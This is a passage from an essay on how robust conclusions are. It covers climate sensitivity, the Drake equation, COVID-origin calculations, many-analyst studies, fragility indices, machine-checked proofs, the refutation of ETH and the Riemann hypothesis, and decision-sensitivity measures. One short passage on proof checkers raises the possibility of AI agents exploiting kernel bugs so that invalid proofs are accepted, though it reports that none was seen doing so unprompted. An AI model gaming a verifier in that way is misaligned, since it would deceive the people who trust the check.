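Several lines of evidence give similar estimates of climate sensitivity, though none is as strong as the ninefold risk in the case against smoking. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined three: the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3.1 °C of warming. They then removed each line of evidence and changed the prior, the distribution they assumed before considering the evidence.

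| Version of the calculation | Median (°C) | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without historical warming | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without warm past climates | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without cold past climates | 3.2 | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without any past climates | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
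| Prior that treats all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally likely | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| That prior, without process evidence | 3.7 | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

The lower limit of the 90% range stays between 2.0 and 2.4 °C, so every version gives a probability of about 95% or more that climate sensitivity is above 2 °C. The upper limit varies more, from 4.6 to 6.9 °C. The baseline gives a probability of at least 95% that the sensitivity is below 5 °C, but six of the other seven versions do not.

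Multiplying the three lines of evidence assumes that their errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could affect more than one line and found that several would partly cancel. For example, if they had misjudged how strongly airborne particles cool the planet, the estimates from recent warming and from the dusty ice age would probably be wrong in opposite directions.

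The process evidence and the historical evidence could share an error. Climate models predict that long-term warming will be fairly even across the tropics, but so far some regions have warmed much more than others. If carbon dioxide causes this uneven pattern and the pattern lasts, both lines of evidence overstate the sensitivity. Allowing for this shared error widened the 90% range based on only those two lines of evidence from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The effect was small because the variance of the shared error was only a third of the process evidence's separate error variance, and a sixth of the historical evidence's.

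Removing some of the evidence does not test how scientists interpret the rest. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) includes an example from the last ice age. Using the 2020 assessment's figures for how cold it was and what caused the cooling, a simple model gives a 90% range of 1.2–3.7 °C for climate sensitivity. Using figures from another study also published in 2020, the same model gives 2.6–4.7 °C.

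Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, also warn that combining conflicting evidence can produce a falsely narrow range. Suppose one method gives 2 °C and another gives 4 °C, each with a standard error of 0.5 °C. If the errors follow bell curves, the standard formula gives 3 °C with a standard error of 0.35 °C, the same result as if both methods had given 3 °C. The formula does not account for the possibility that the methods are measuring different things. Published estimates of the ice age's cooling have this problem. If all the studies measure the same quantity and differ only by their stated errors, the 90% range for the cooling is 4.5–4.8 °C. If the studies may also differ for other reasons, the range is 4.8–5.9 °C.

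Newer estimates mostly agree about the lower limit but not the upper one. Ice sheets changed where the oceans cooled during the ice age, which made the climate more sensitive then than it is to carbon dioxide now. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) corrects for this and gives 2.9 °C, with a 90% range of 2.1–4.1 °C. *Paleoclimate Pattern Effects in the Pliocene and Last Glacial Maximum* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar correction for a warm period about three million years ago and gives 2.8 °C, with a range of 2.1–4.0 °C.

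Satellite measurements, by contrast, suggest a higher climate sensitivity. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) estimated a related quantity, the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Their range was 1.9–2.6 °C, compared with 1.2–2.4 °C in earlier assessments, and they conclude that the most sensitive climate models are becoming harder to rule out. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* reports a comparison of satellite data with 37 models that also makes low sensitivities less likely. A sensitivity well below 2 °C would conflict with both the satellite results and those in the previous paragraph, while one of 4.5 °C would conflict only with those in the previous paragraph.

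### The Drake equation

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Many published estimates are above 100, yet astronomers have found no other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

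*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single value for each factor in the estimate of how many civilisations exist. In its simplified example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor makes that chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if the nine values are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

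Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations. In the second, however, a few combinations of high values account for much of that average, and the median is only about 9. Single values are therefore safe here for estimating the expected number of civilisations, but not for judging whether there are any.

Sandberg and colleagues applied this idea to the real equation in two ways. They first combined published values at random, taking each factor from a different author. They then chose their own distribution for each factor.

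| | Published values, recombined | Sandberg and colleagues' distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations in the galaxy | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median | 100 | 0.32 |
| Probability that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Probability that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The factor for the origin of life has by far the largest effect on the second column. Sandberg and colleagues set its median at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy is 41%.

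Nobody can measure that standard deviation. If it were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the other distributions would still give roughly a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, but only about a 1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Being alone in the galaxy would be unsurprising with either value, but the claim that we may well be alone in the observable universe depends on the larger one.

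The failure to find other civilisations raises these probabilities by an amount that depends on what astronomers could have detected. Hearing nothing from nearby stars raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to between 53% and 57%. If civilisations would normally have spread through the galaxy by now, the lack of signs of them raises it to 99.6%. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life rarely starts, and very weak evidence that civilisations soon die out. They say this could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the origin of life and intelligence to less than seven orders of magnitude.

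### The origin of COVID-19

Bayesian calculations of whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory have given high probabilities to opposite answers. Steven Quay, a physician, published one in 2021 that started with a 1.2% probability of a laboratory origin and ended with 99.8%. Rootclaim, a company that publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions, put the probability of a laboratory origin at about 90%. Its founder, Saar Wilf, then staked $100,000 on a debate with Peter Miller, who defended an animal origin, and in 2024 both judges decided for Miller. The blogger Scott Alexander compared calculations by six people, including the debaters and the judges, and found that their odds differed by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

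Much of the disagreement concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals and was linked to many of the earliest known cases. Suppose that animals start pandemics 20 times as often as laboratories do. Suppose also that an outbreak in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory favours a laboratory origin by a factor of 50, and that an unusual feature of the virus favours it by a factor of 4. These invented but moderate numbers give odds of 10 to 1 for a laboratory origin. If the market cases favour an animal origin by a factor of 1,000, the final odds are 100 to 1 for an animal origin. If the factor is only 3, the final odds are about 3 to 1 for a laboratory origin.

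People who choose the large factor argue that a laboratory leak could have surfaced in thousands of places in Wuhan, so surfacing at one of the few that sold suspect animals would be a remarkable coincidence. People who choose the small factor argue that a crowded market can amplify an outbreak that began elsewhere, and that doctors looked for early cases partly by asking about the market. The two sides therefore disagree about how the data were produced, and refining the other inputs would not resolve that.

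Technical errors can also change an input considerably. Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022), in *The Molecular Epidemiology of Multiple Zoonotic Origins of SARS-CoV-2*, used simulations to argue that the virus entered humans at least twice, which would favour an animal origin. After they corrected errors in their code, the factor by which the data favoured two introductions over one fell from about 60 to about 4.

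### Different analysts, the same data

Before analysts compute any probability, they choose which cases to exclude, which variables to adjust for, and which statistical model to use. Several large projects have measured how much these choices affect the results by giving the same data to different analysts.

In *Investigating the Analytical Robustness of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues had at least five analysts independently re-examine a claim from each of 100 published studies. The analysts reached the same conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, no clear effect 24% of the time, and the opposite effect 2% of the time. Their estimates varied more than their conclusions, and only about a third were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate.

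Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same Data, Different Analysts*, gave 174 teams one or both of two ecological data sets. Most teams that analysed the blue tit data found that nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, although the size of the effect ranged from large to almost nothing, and a few results pointed the other way. The average effect of grass cover on the number of eucalyptus seedlings was close to zero, but about a third of the results were statistically significant in one direction or the other. A reader who saw only one analysis would usually have got the right impression about the blue tits, but could have concluded that grass cover increases the number of eucalyptus seedlings, reduces it or has no clear effect.

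For *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues organised checks of 110 recent articles from leading economics and political science journals. When the checkers made other reasonable choices in the analysis, about 70% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and kept the same sign. This is close to the 74% in the other project, although the two projects used different methods and kinds of study.

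Analysts can disagree much more when theory gives them little guidance. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates were not statistically significant in 58% of cases, significantly negative in 25% and significantly positive in 17%. The researchers recorded every choice they could identify, but those choices explained less than 5% of the variation, so a reader could not have predicted a team's answer from a description of its methods.

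Some of this variation arises because analysts answer different questions. In an earlier project, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 found a significant effect. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed that project and argued that the organisers had worded the question so loosely that some teams estimated a causal effect and others a simple association. Taking the majority verdict would not solve this, because a majority can misread the question in the same way.

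### Dependence on a few observations

A conclusion can also depend on a small part of the data, even if everyone agrees how to analyse it. For clinical trials, the usual measure of this is the fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. Suppose that 1 of 100 patients dies with a new drug and 9 of 100 die without it. The p-value is 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more patient on the drug had died, the p-value would be 0.058, so the fragility index is 1.

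Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) calculated the fragility index for 399 trials in leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of the trials, the index was smaller than the number of patients the researchers had lost track of, so knowing those patients' outcomes could in principle have made the result statistically insignificant.

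Critics object that the index adds little to the p-value. Carter, McKie and Storlie (2017) called it "a P-value in sheep's clothing", because the two are closely related in trials of similar size. Low values also result partly from good planning. Ethics committees and funders discourage trials larger than necessary, so many successful trials only just reach significance. The index also counts how many outcomes must change but doesn't account for how likely those changes are.

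The index is also difficult to compare between trials of different sizes. If 200 of 4,000 patients die with a drug and 250 of 4,000 die without it, the p-value is 0.017, almost the same as in the small trial, but the index is 9. The large trial looks more robust when the index is read as a number of patients, but more fragile when it is read as a share of all patients, because 9 in 8,000 is much less than 1 in 200.

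Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask whether removing a small share of the data, such as 1%, could reverse a conclusion. Checking every possible removal is impractical, since there are more than 10^23 ways to remove 10 observations from 1,000. Their method calculates, for each observation, how much the result would change if it counted slightly less, then ranks the observations by that effect and adds up the effects of the most influential ones. The analyst can then rerun the analysis without those observations to confirm the result.

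A study of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households estimated a slightly negative effect on business profits that was not statistically significant. Removing one household made the estimate positive, and removing 15 made it positive and significant. Several other well-known economic results also reversed when less than 1% of the data was removed, but some did not.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this sensitivity. Suppose the observations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Removing the highest 1% lowers their average by about 0.027σ, however many there are. With 10,000 observations, an average of 0.025σ is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is statistically significant, but removing the highest 1% makes it negative. With a million observations, the same average is 25 standard errors above zero and could hardly be due to chance, but the same removal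 still makes it negative. Results pass this test when the effect is large compared with the variation between individual observations.

The main objection to the test is that it removes whichever 1% of observations would change the result most, so a small average effect may be real even though it fails. The test matters most when a conclusion has to apply to people outside the study, because a few unusual households in one sample may have no counterparts elsewhere. Passing is not a guarantee either. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found that the fast approximation can miss a damaging set of observations when several outliers mask one another's influence, so that removing any one of them changes little but removing them all changes the result.

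## Mathematical proofs and results that rest on an unproved assumption

A mathematical proof usually needs every one of its steps, so it is as fragile in form as an argument can be, even though it has no outliers or hidden confounders. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each is independently correct with probability 0.999, all of them are correct with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Without independence, the probability that the whole proof is correct has no guaranteed minimum above zero, because ρ is 1,000 and the steps' error probabilities of 0.001 can add up to 1.

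In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so the result of a long calculation is only probable. He added that any estimate of one's own reliability is also uncertain, as is the estimate of that uncertainty, and thought that these repeated doubts must reduce the original probability to nothing.

That last inference does not follow, because an error rate can be lower than estimated as well as higher. Suppose the error rate per step is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but the probability that the whole proof is correct rises from 37% to 57%, the average of 100% and 13.5%.

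### Why theorems usually survive

A theorem can be true even if its proof contains an error. If each step of a proof has a 0.001 chance of containing an error, and mathematicians can repair 95% of errors without changing the theorem, then each step has a 0.00005 chance of containing an irreparable error. A 1,000-step proof then has about a 95% chance of containing no irreparable errors.

The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is the largest test of this so far. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems in the published articles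 were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but another 34 were noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages.

The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the flaw to a claim in a 1986 proof that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. Mathematicians had announced the classification as complete in 1983, but according to the same report they closed another gap only in 2004, with 1,221 pages of further proof.

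If each of the 34 noteworthy problems had independently had a 10% chance of being fatal, the classification would have had only a 3% chance of surviving, so fatal errors were probably rare in this proof. But the proof is not typical, because experts had used the theorem for decades, which gave a fatal error plenty of time to come to light. Newer work is less safe. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error.

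Theorems also survive because mathematicians often prove them in several ways, and only one of the proofs has to be right. If three independent proofs each have a 37% chance of being correct, there is a 75% chance that at least one is. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later. Proofs that simplify an earlier one may share its central idea, so they are not fully independent. But a shorter proof has fewer places for a mistake, and more people can read it.

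Mathematicians can also test a theorem by checking its implications against established results and computed examples, which a false theorem may contradict. If each test is twice as likely to succeed when the theorem is true as when it is false, five independent successes raise the theorem's probability from 37% to 95%. Computed examples can mislead, however. The number of primes up to x is smaller than a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral li(x), for every x that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often.

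### What machine checking leaves uncertain

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had doubts about one of his own proofs and publicly backed a project that succeeded in checking it in Lean (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from those rules, so a single invalid step makes it reject the whole proof.

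Long proofs need very reliable checking because small chances of error in each line accumulate. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the proof would have only about one chance in 24 million of being error-free. Machine checking replaces these millions of small risks with a few larger ones, mainly that the formal statement doesn't match the hypothesis or that the checker has a bug.

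A computer can verify a proof of a statement that differs from the one people care about. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. That version is false, so it can't be proved, but a misstatement can also be true and easier to prove than the real theorem. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

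The statement of the classification is hard to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Because the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition that wrongly left out a group would make the statement false, and no proof could exist. But the proof would not expose a definition that was too broad, because the statement would still be true with extra groups on the list.

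The Riemann hypothesis is much safer in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

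The other risk is a bug that makes the kernel accept an invalid proof. AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being told to. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, which works as long as they do not share a bug.

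Breitner also supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with its own proof of correctness. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, where the same bugs are unlikely.

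Several people ran these checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The shorter version rewrites the original and is not a separate route to the theorem, but the checks leave very little room for an error in either.

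### Results that lost their assumption

A correct proof can leave its conclusion uncertain if it starts from an unproved assumption. Suppose 20 theorems each depend on a different assumption, and each assumption is independently true with probability 0.95. On average one theorem loses its support, and there is a 36% chance that all 20 keep theirs. If all 20 depend on the same assumption, the average loss is still one theorem, but there is a 95% chance that they all keep their support and a 5% chance that they all lose it.

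This happened to results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true when it consists of many conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination of n variables takes about 2^n steps. ETH said that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

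2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c. The refutation also disproves the strong version of the hypothesis (SETH), because SETH implies ETH.

The consequences differ from one result to another. ETH implies that finding the largest clique in a network of n points, meaning the largest set in which every two points are connected, takes time that grows like 2^(cn). That conclusion is now false, because the new algorithm also solves the clique problem faster than ETH allowed. The algorithm applies because the clique problem can be translated into 3-SAT with one variable for each point and a proportional number of extra variables to count the chosen points.

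Other results lost their proofs but may still be true. One was that no algorithm can find a clique of a given size k much faster than by trying every set of k points. Another, which followed from SETH, was that no algorithm can compute edit distance in substantially less than quadratic time. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another, and quadratic time means that doubling the length of the texts quadruples the work. The refutation removes this reason to think a faster edit distance algorithm is impossible, but it does not provide one.

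Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that computer scientists could not be completely confident in SETH and similar assumptions, but were unlikely to disprove them soon. SETH lasted another ten years. The main evidence for such assumptions is often that many people have looked for a faster algorithm and failed. Those failures are correlated, because people with the same training tend to try similar ideas.

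Conclusions that needed only a weaker assumption survived the refutation of ETH. If P ≠ NP, for example, the clique problem still has no algorithm whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of n. The refutation showed that 3-SAT does not need exponential time, but the new algorithm would still take impractically long on hard cases with a million variables. The exponent in its running time is n multiplied by log log n/√log n and an unstated constant. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the multiplier is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.46 for 10^100 variables.

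Some assumptions imply their consequences and are also implied by them. The 3SUM conjecture concerns the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an older text, which its author now calls dated, that counts 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM. Either all of these problems have algorithms substantially faster than quadratic or none does, so one such algorithm would refute the conjectured time bound for every problem in the group. Many consequences of ETH, by contrast, can remain true even if ETH is false.

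### Results that gained a proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned many conditional theorems into unconditional ones. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on one line in the complex plane. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* defines the generalised hypothesis as the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions, which includes the ordinary hypothesis as a special case. These functions encode how the primes are distributed among the possible remainders when divided by a fixed number, such as how many primes end in 7.

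Alpöge's proof covers both the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalised form. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that "generalised" here means Dirichlet L-functions only, and some theorems assume the hypothesis for other functions as well.

| Result | What it assumed | Status after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The number of primes up to x differs from li(x) by less than √x ln x/(8π), for x of at least 2,657 | Ordinary hypothesis | Unconditional |
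| The Miller test proves that n is prime if it passes with every base up to 2(ln n)² | Generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | Unconditional |
| For infinitely many primes p, the decimal of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits, as 1/7 does after 6 | The hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, a wider family | Still conditional |

The ordinary Riemann hypothesis gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating the number of primes, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. For example, there are roughly 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100, and under the hypothesis the estimate li(x) is off by less than 10^51.

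The second result strengthens the Miller–Rabin test. If the generalised hypothesis is true, every odd composite number fails the test with at least one small base. Checking fewer than a million bases would therefore prove that a 300-digit number is prime, while trial division would require dividing by all the primes up to about 10^150. A fast test for primes exists even if both hypotheses are false, because Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found one in 2002 that assumes neither.

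Christopher Hooley proved the third result in 1967 as part of a theorem about a conjecture of Emil Artin. Proving the result unconditionally would require a further extension of Alpöge's proof or a different argument.

Most mathematicians already believed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, partly because of numerical tests. Platt (2016), in *Numerical computations concerning the GRH*, verified it up to a limited height for all the relevant Dirichlet L-functions with moduli up to 400,000. Proving the hypothesis may therefore have changed the probabilities of its consequences only slightly. If the hypothesis had a 95% chance of being true and a theorem's derivation from it had a 98% chance of being correct, the argument established the theorem with probability 93%. That probability is now 98%, because only a mistake in the derivation could undermine the argument.

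Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that among the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers, only finitely many have any given class number, which measures how far unique factorisation into primes fails. Erich Hecke showed that this follows if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In the 1930s, Max Deuring, Louis Mordell and Hans Heilbronn completed a proof that it also follows if the hypothesis is false. Together, the two results prove Gauss's conjecture, although nobody yet knows whether the hypothesis is true.

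## Whether sensitivity can be measured beforehand

Computer scientists knew in advance which results would lose their support if the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, because the papers that relied on it stated it as an assumption. Elsewhere, people seldom know beforehand what would overturn a conclusion, because an argument's sensitivity depends on which of its subclaims are true, and they don't know that yet.

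Trial division is an extreme case because anyone who knew ρ would already know whether the number is prime. For a number just above a million, ρ is 168 if the number is prime and 1 if it is not. In most arguments, ρ is less closely tied to the answer, and incomplete knowledge of the subclaims still provides some information about sensitivity.

### The aggregation rule alone

Someone who knows only the aggregation rule can calculate the lowest and highest ρ over all combinations of truth values. The table gives both values for 99 subclaims.

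| Aggregation rule | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 1 | 99 |
| One suffices | 1 | 99 |
| Most must hold | 1.98 | 50 |
| An even number must fail (parity) | 99 | 99 |

The highest sensitivity gives a guarantee that can be calculated without knowing any of the answers. If each of 99 findings is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, a majority verdict is wrong at most 5% of the time, however close the vote. But few real findings are that reliable, and at higher error rates the guarantee is far too cautious if most of the findings agree. Parity is the only one of these rules whose sensitivity can be determined from the rule alone.

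### Checking at the claimed answers

Usually the person making an argument also says which subclaims are true. A checker can then calculate ρ at those answers without knowing whether they are right. This is enough to show that an argument is fragile, although it does not measure the sensitivity at the true answers.

Suppose someone claims that most of 99 papers support a drug, when only 49 do. They have to misreport at least one paper and can choose how many more.

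| Papers claimed to support the drug | ρ at the claimed answers | Fewest false claims | Chance that checking one claimed supporter at random exposes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 66 | 3.9 | 17 | 26% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 50 | 51% |

The true ρ is 50 in all three rows. A claim of 50 papers is hard to refute by spot checks, but a checker can see from the claim itself that it is fragile and reject it for that reason. Claiming more support makes the argument look robust, but requires so many false claims that a few spot checks will probably find one.

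The same reasoning works for any aggregation rule. If the conclusion is wrong, correcting all the false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. A check guided by the dual weights then finds a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Li and colleagues base a debate method on this. They emphasise that the checker needs to understand only the structure of the argument. The checker must also be sure that the aggregation rule is right, and the method rejects some true conclusions, such as one that 50 of 99 papers really support.

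Calculating ρ can take a lot of computation. An argument with q subclaims has 2^q − 1 non-empty sets of subclaims, and all of them are sensitive blocks when the conclusion requires every subclaim and every subclaim holds. The linear program can therefore have up to that many blocks, which is about 1,000 for ten subclaims and 6 × 10^29 for 99. For a majority vote, the formula m/k gives ρ without the linear program. For a less regular rule, the person making the argument can propose weights for the subclaims. If the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1, ρ is no higher than the sum of all the weights, but someone still has to confirm that this holds for every block.

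### Rough probabilities

People who have a rough probability for each subclaim can test whether the verdict depends on the exact numbers. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) describes a small intrusion-detection system that can illustrate three such tests. An intrusion has a prior probability of 0.50. Four sensors report independently; two weak ones are each right 55% of the time, and two stronger ones are right 60% and 65% of the time. The operator raises an alarm if the probability of an intrusion is at least 0.55. If the two weak sensors report an intrusion and the operator has not seen the others, that probability is 0.60. If the two stronger ones report it instead, the probability is 0.74.

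Analysts test whether a drug is cost-effective using repeated random draws, a method called Monte Carlo perturbation. The same method can test the alarm decision. If the prior odds and the two likelihood ratios have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural log-odds (a factor of about 1.2), the decision holds over many draws 72% of the time with the weak sensors and 99% with the stronger ones.

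Admissible deviation is how far a single parameter can move, down or up, before the most likely answer changes. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013) introduced it in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* because the steepness of a slope does not by itself show whether that answer is at risk. With the weak sensors, the prior can fall by 0.10 before "no intrusion" becomes more likely. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) points out that when someone acts at a threshold, sensitivity concerns the decision as well as the probability. The operator acts at 0.55, so a fall of only 0.05 in the prior is enough to cancel the alarm.

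Same-decision probability concerns evidence that nobody has seen yet, whereas the other two tests concern errors in the numbers. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed it in 2010. It is the probability that the decision would stay the same if the decision-maker saw the remaining evidence:

SDP = Σ P(h | e), summed over every outcome h of the unseen evidence for which P(d | h, e) ≥ T

Here e is the evidence so far, d is the hypothesis, and T is the decision threshold. With the weak sensors, the two unseen sensors have four possible combinations of reports:

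| Third sensor | Fourth sensor | Probability of these reports | Probability of an intrusion | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Intrusion | 0.29 | 0.81 | Yes |
| No intrusion | Intrusion | 0.24 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Intrusion | No intrusion | 0.23 | 0.547 | No |
| No intrusion | No intrusion | 0.24 | 0.35 | No |

The same-decision probability is 53%, the sum of the first two rows. With the stronger sensors, it is 100%, because the weak ones cannot reverse the alarm even if both report no intrusion.

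| Test | Two weak sensors | Two stronger sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo draws that keep the decision | 72% | 99% |
| Fall in the prior that cancels the alarm | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Same-decision probability | 53% | 100% |

The tests agree here, but they can disagree. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the threshold is 0.50. With one set of sensors, the probability of an intrusion is 0.775 and the same-decision probability is 78%. With a different set, the probability is 0.599 but the same-decision probability is 100%, because the unseen sensors are too weak to change the decision. New evidence is therefore less likely to change the decision with the narrower margin, though a smaller error in the prior could change it.

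The same-decision probability can itself be sensitive to small changes. In the second case, lowering the prior from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces it from 100% to about 70%, because two negative reports would then be just enough to reverse the decision. In the weak-sensor example, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.54 raises it from 53% to 76%. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies how robust the measure is to changes in the threshold.

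A high same-decision probability also doesn't mean further evidence is worthless. Chen and colleagues describe an investor who plans to leave $5 million in the bank. Research into a start-up has a 99% chance of leaving that plan unchanged. But changing the plan would be so profitable in the remaining 1% of cases that the research would raise the investor's expected gain from $500,000 to $1.18 million.

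### Sensitivity in real networks

Van der Gaag and Renooij tested a network that estimates the stage of a patient's oesophageal cancer. It has 42 variables and 932 parameters. For one patient, lowering a single parameter from 0.05 to 0.048 changed the most likely stage. This parameter was the chance that a CT scan wrongly shows the tumour invading the space between the lungs. For another patient, the chance that a CT scan wrongly shows cancer in the lungs could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the most likely stage.

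Testing the network before entering a patient's data shows only part of its sensitivity. Without any patient data, 206 parameters affected the probabilities of the stages. With data from 156 real patients, the number varied from patient to patient and reached 826. Van der Gaag and Renooij concluded that sensitivity varies between applications, contrary to earlier suggestions that such networks are generally insensitive to errors in their parameters.

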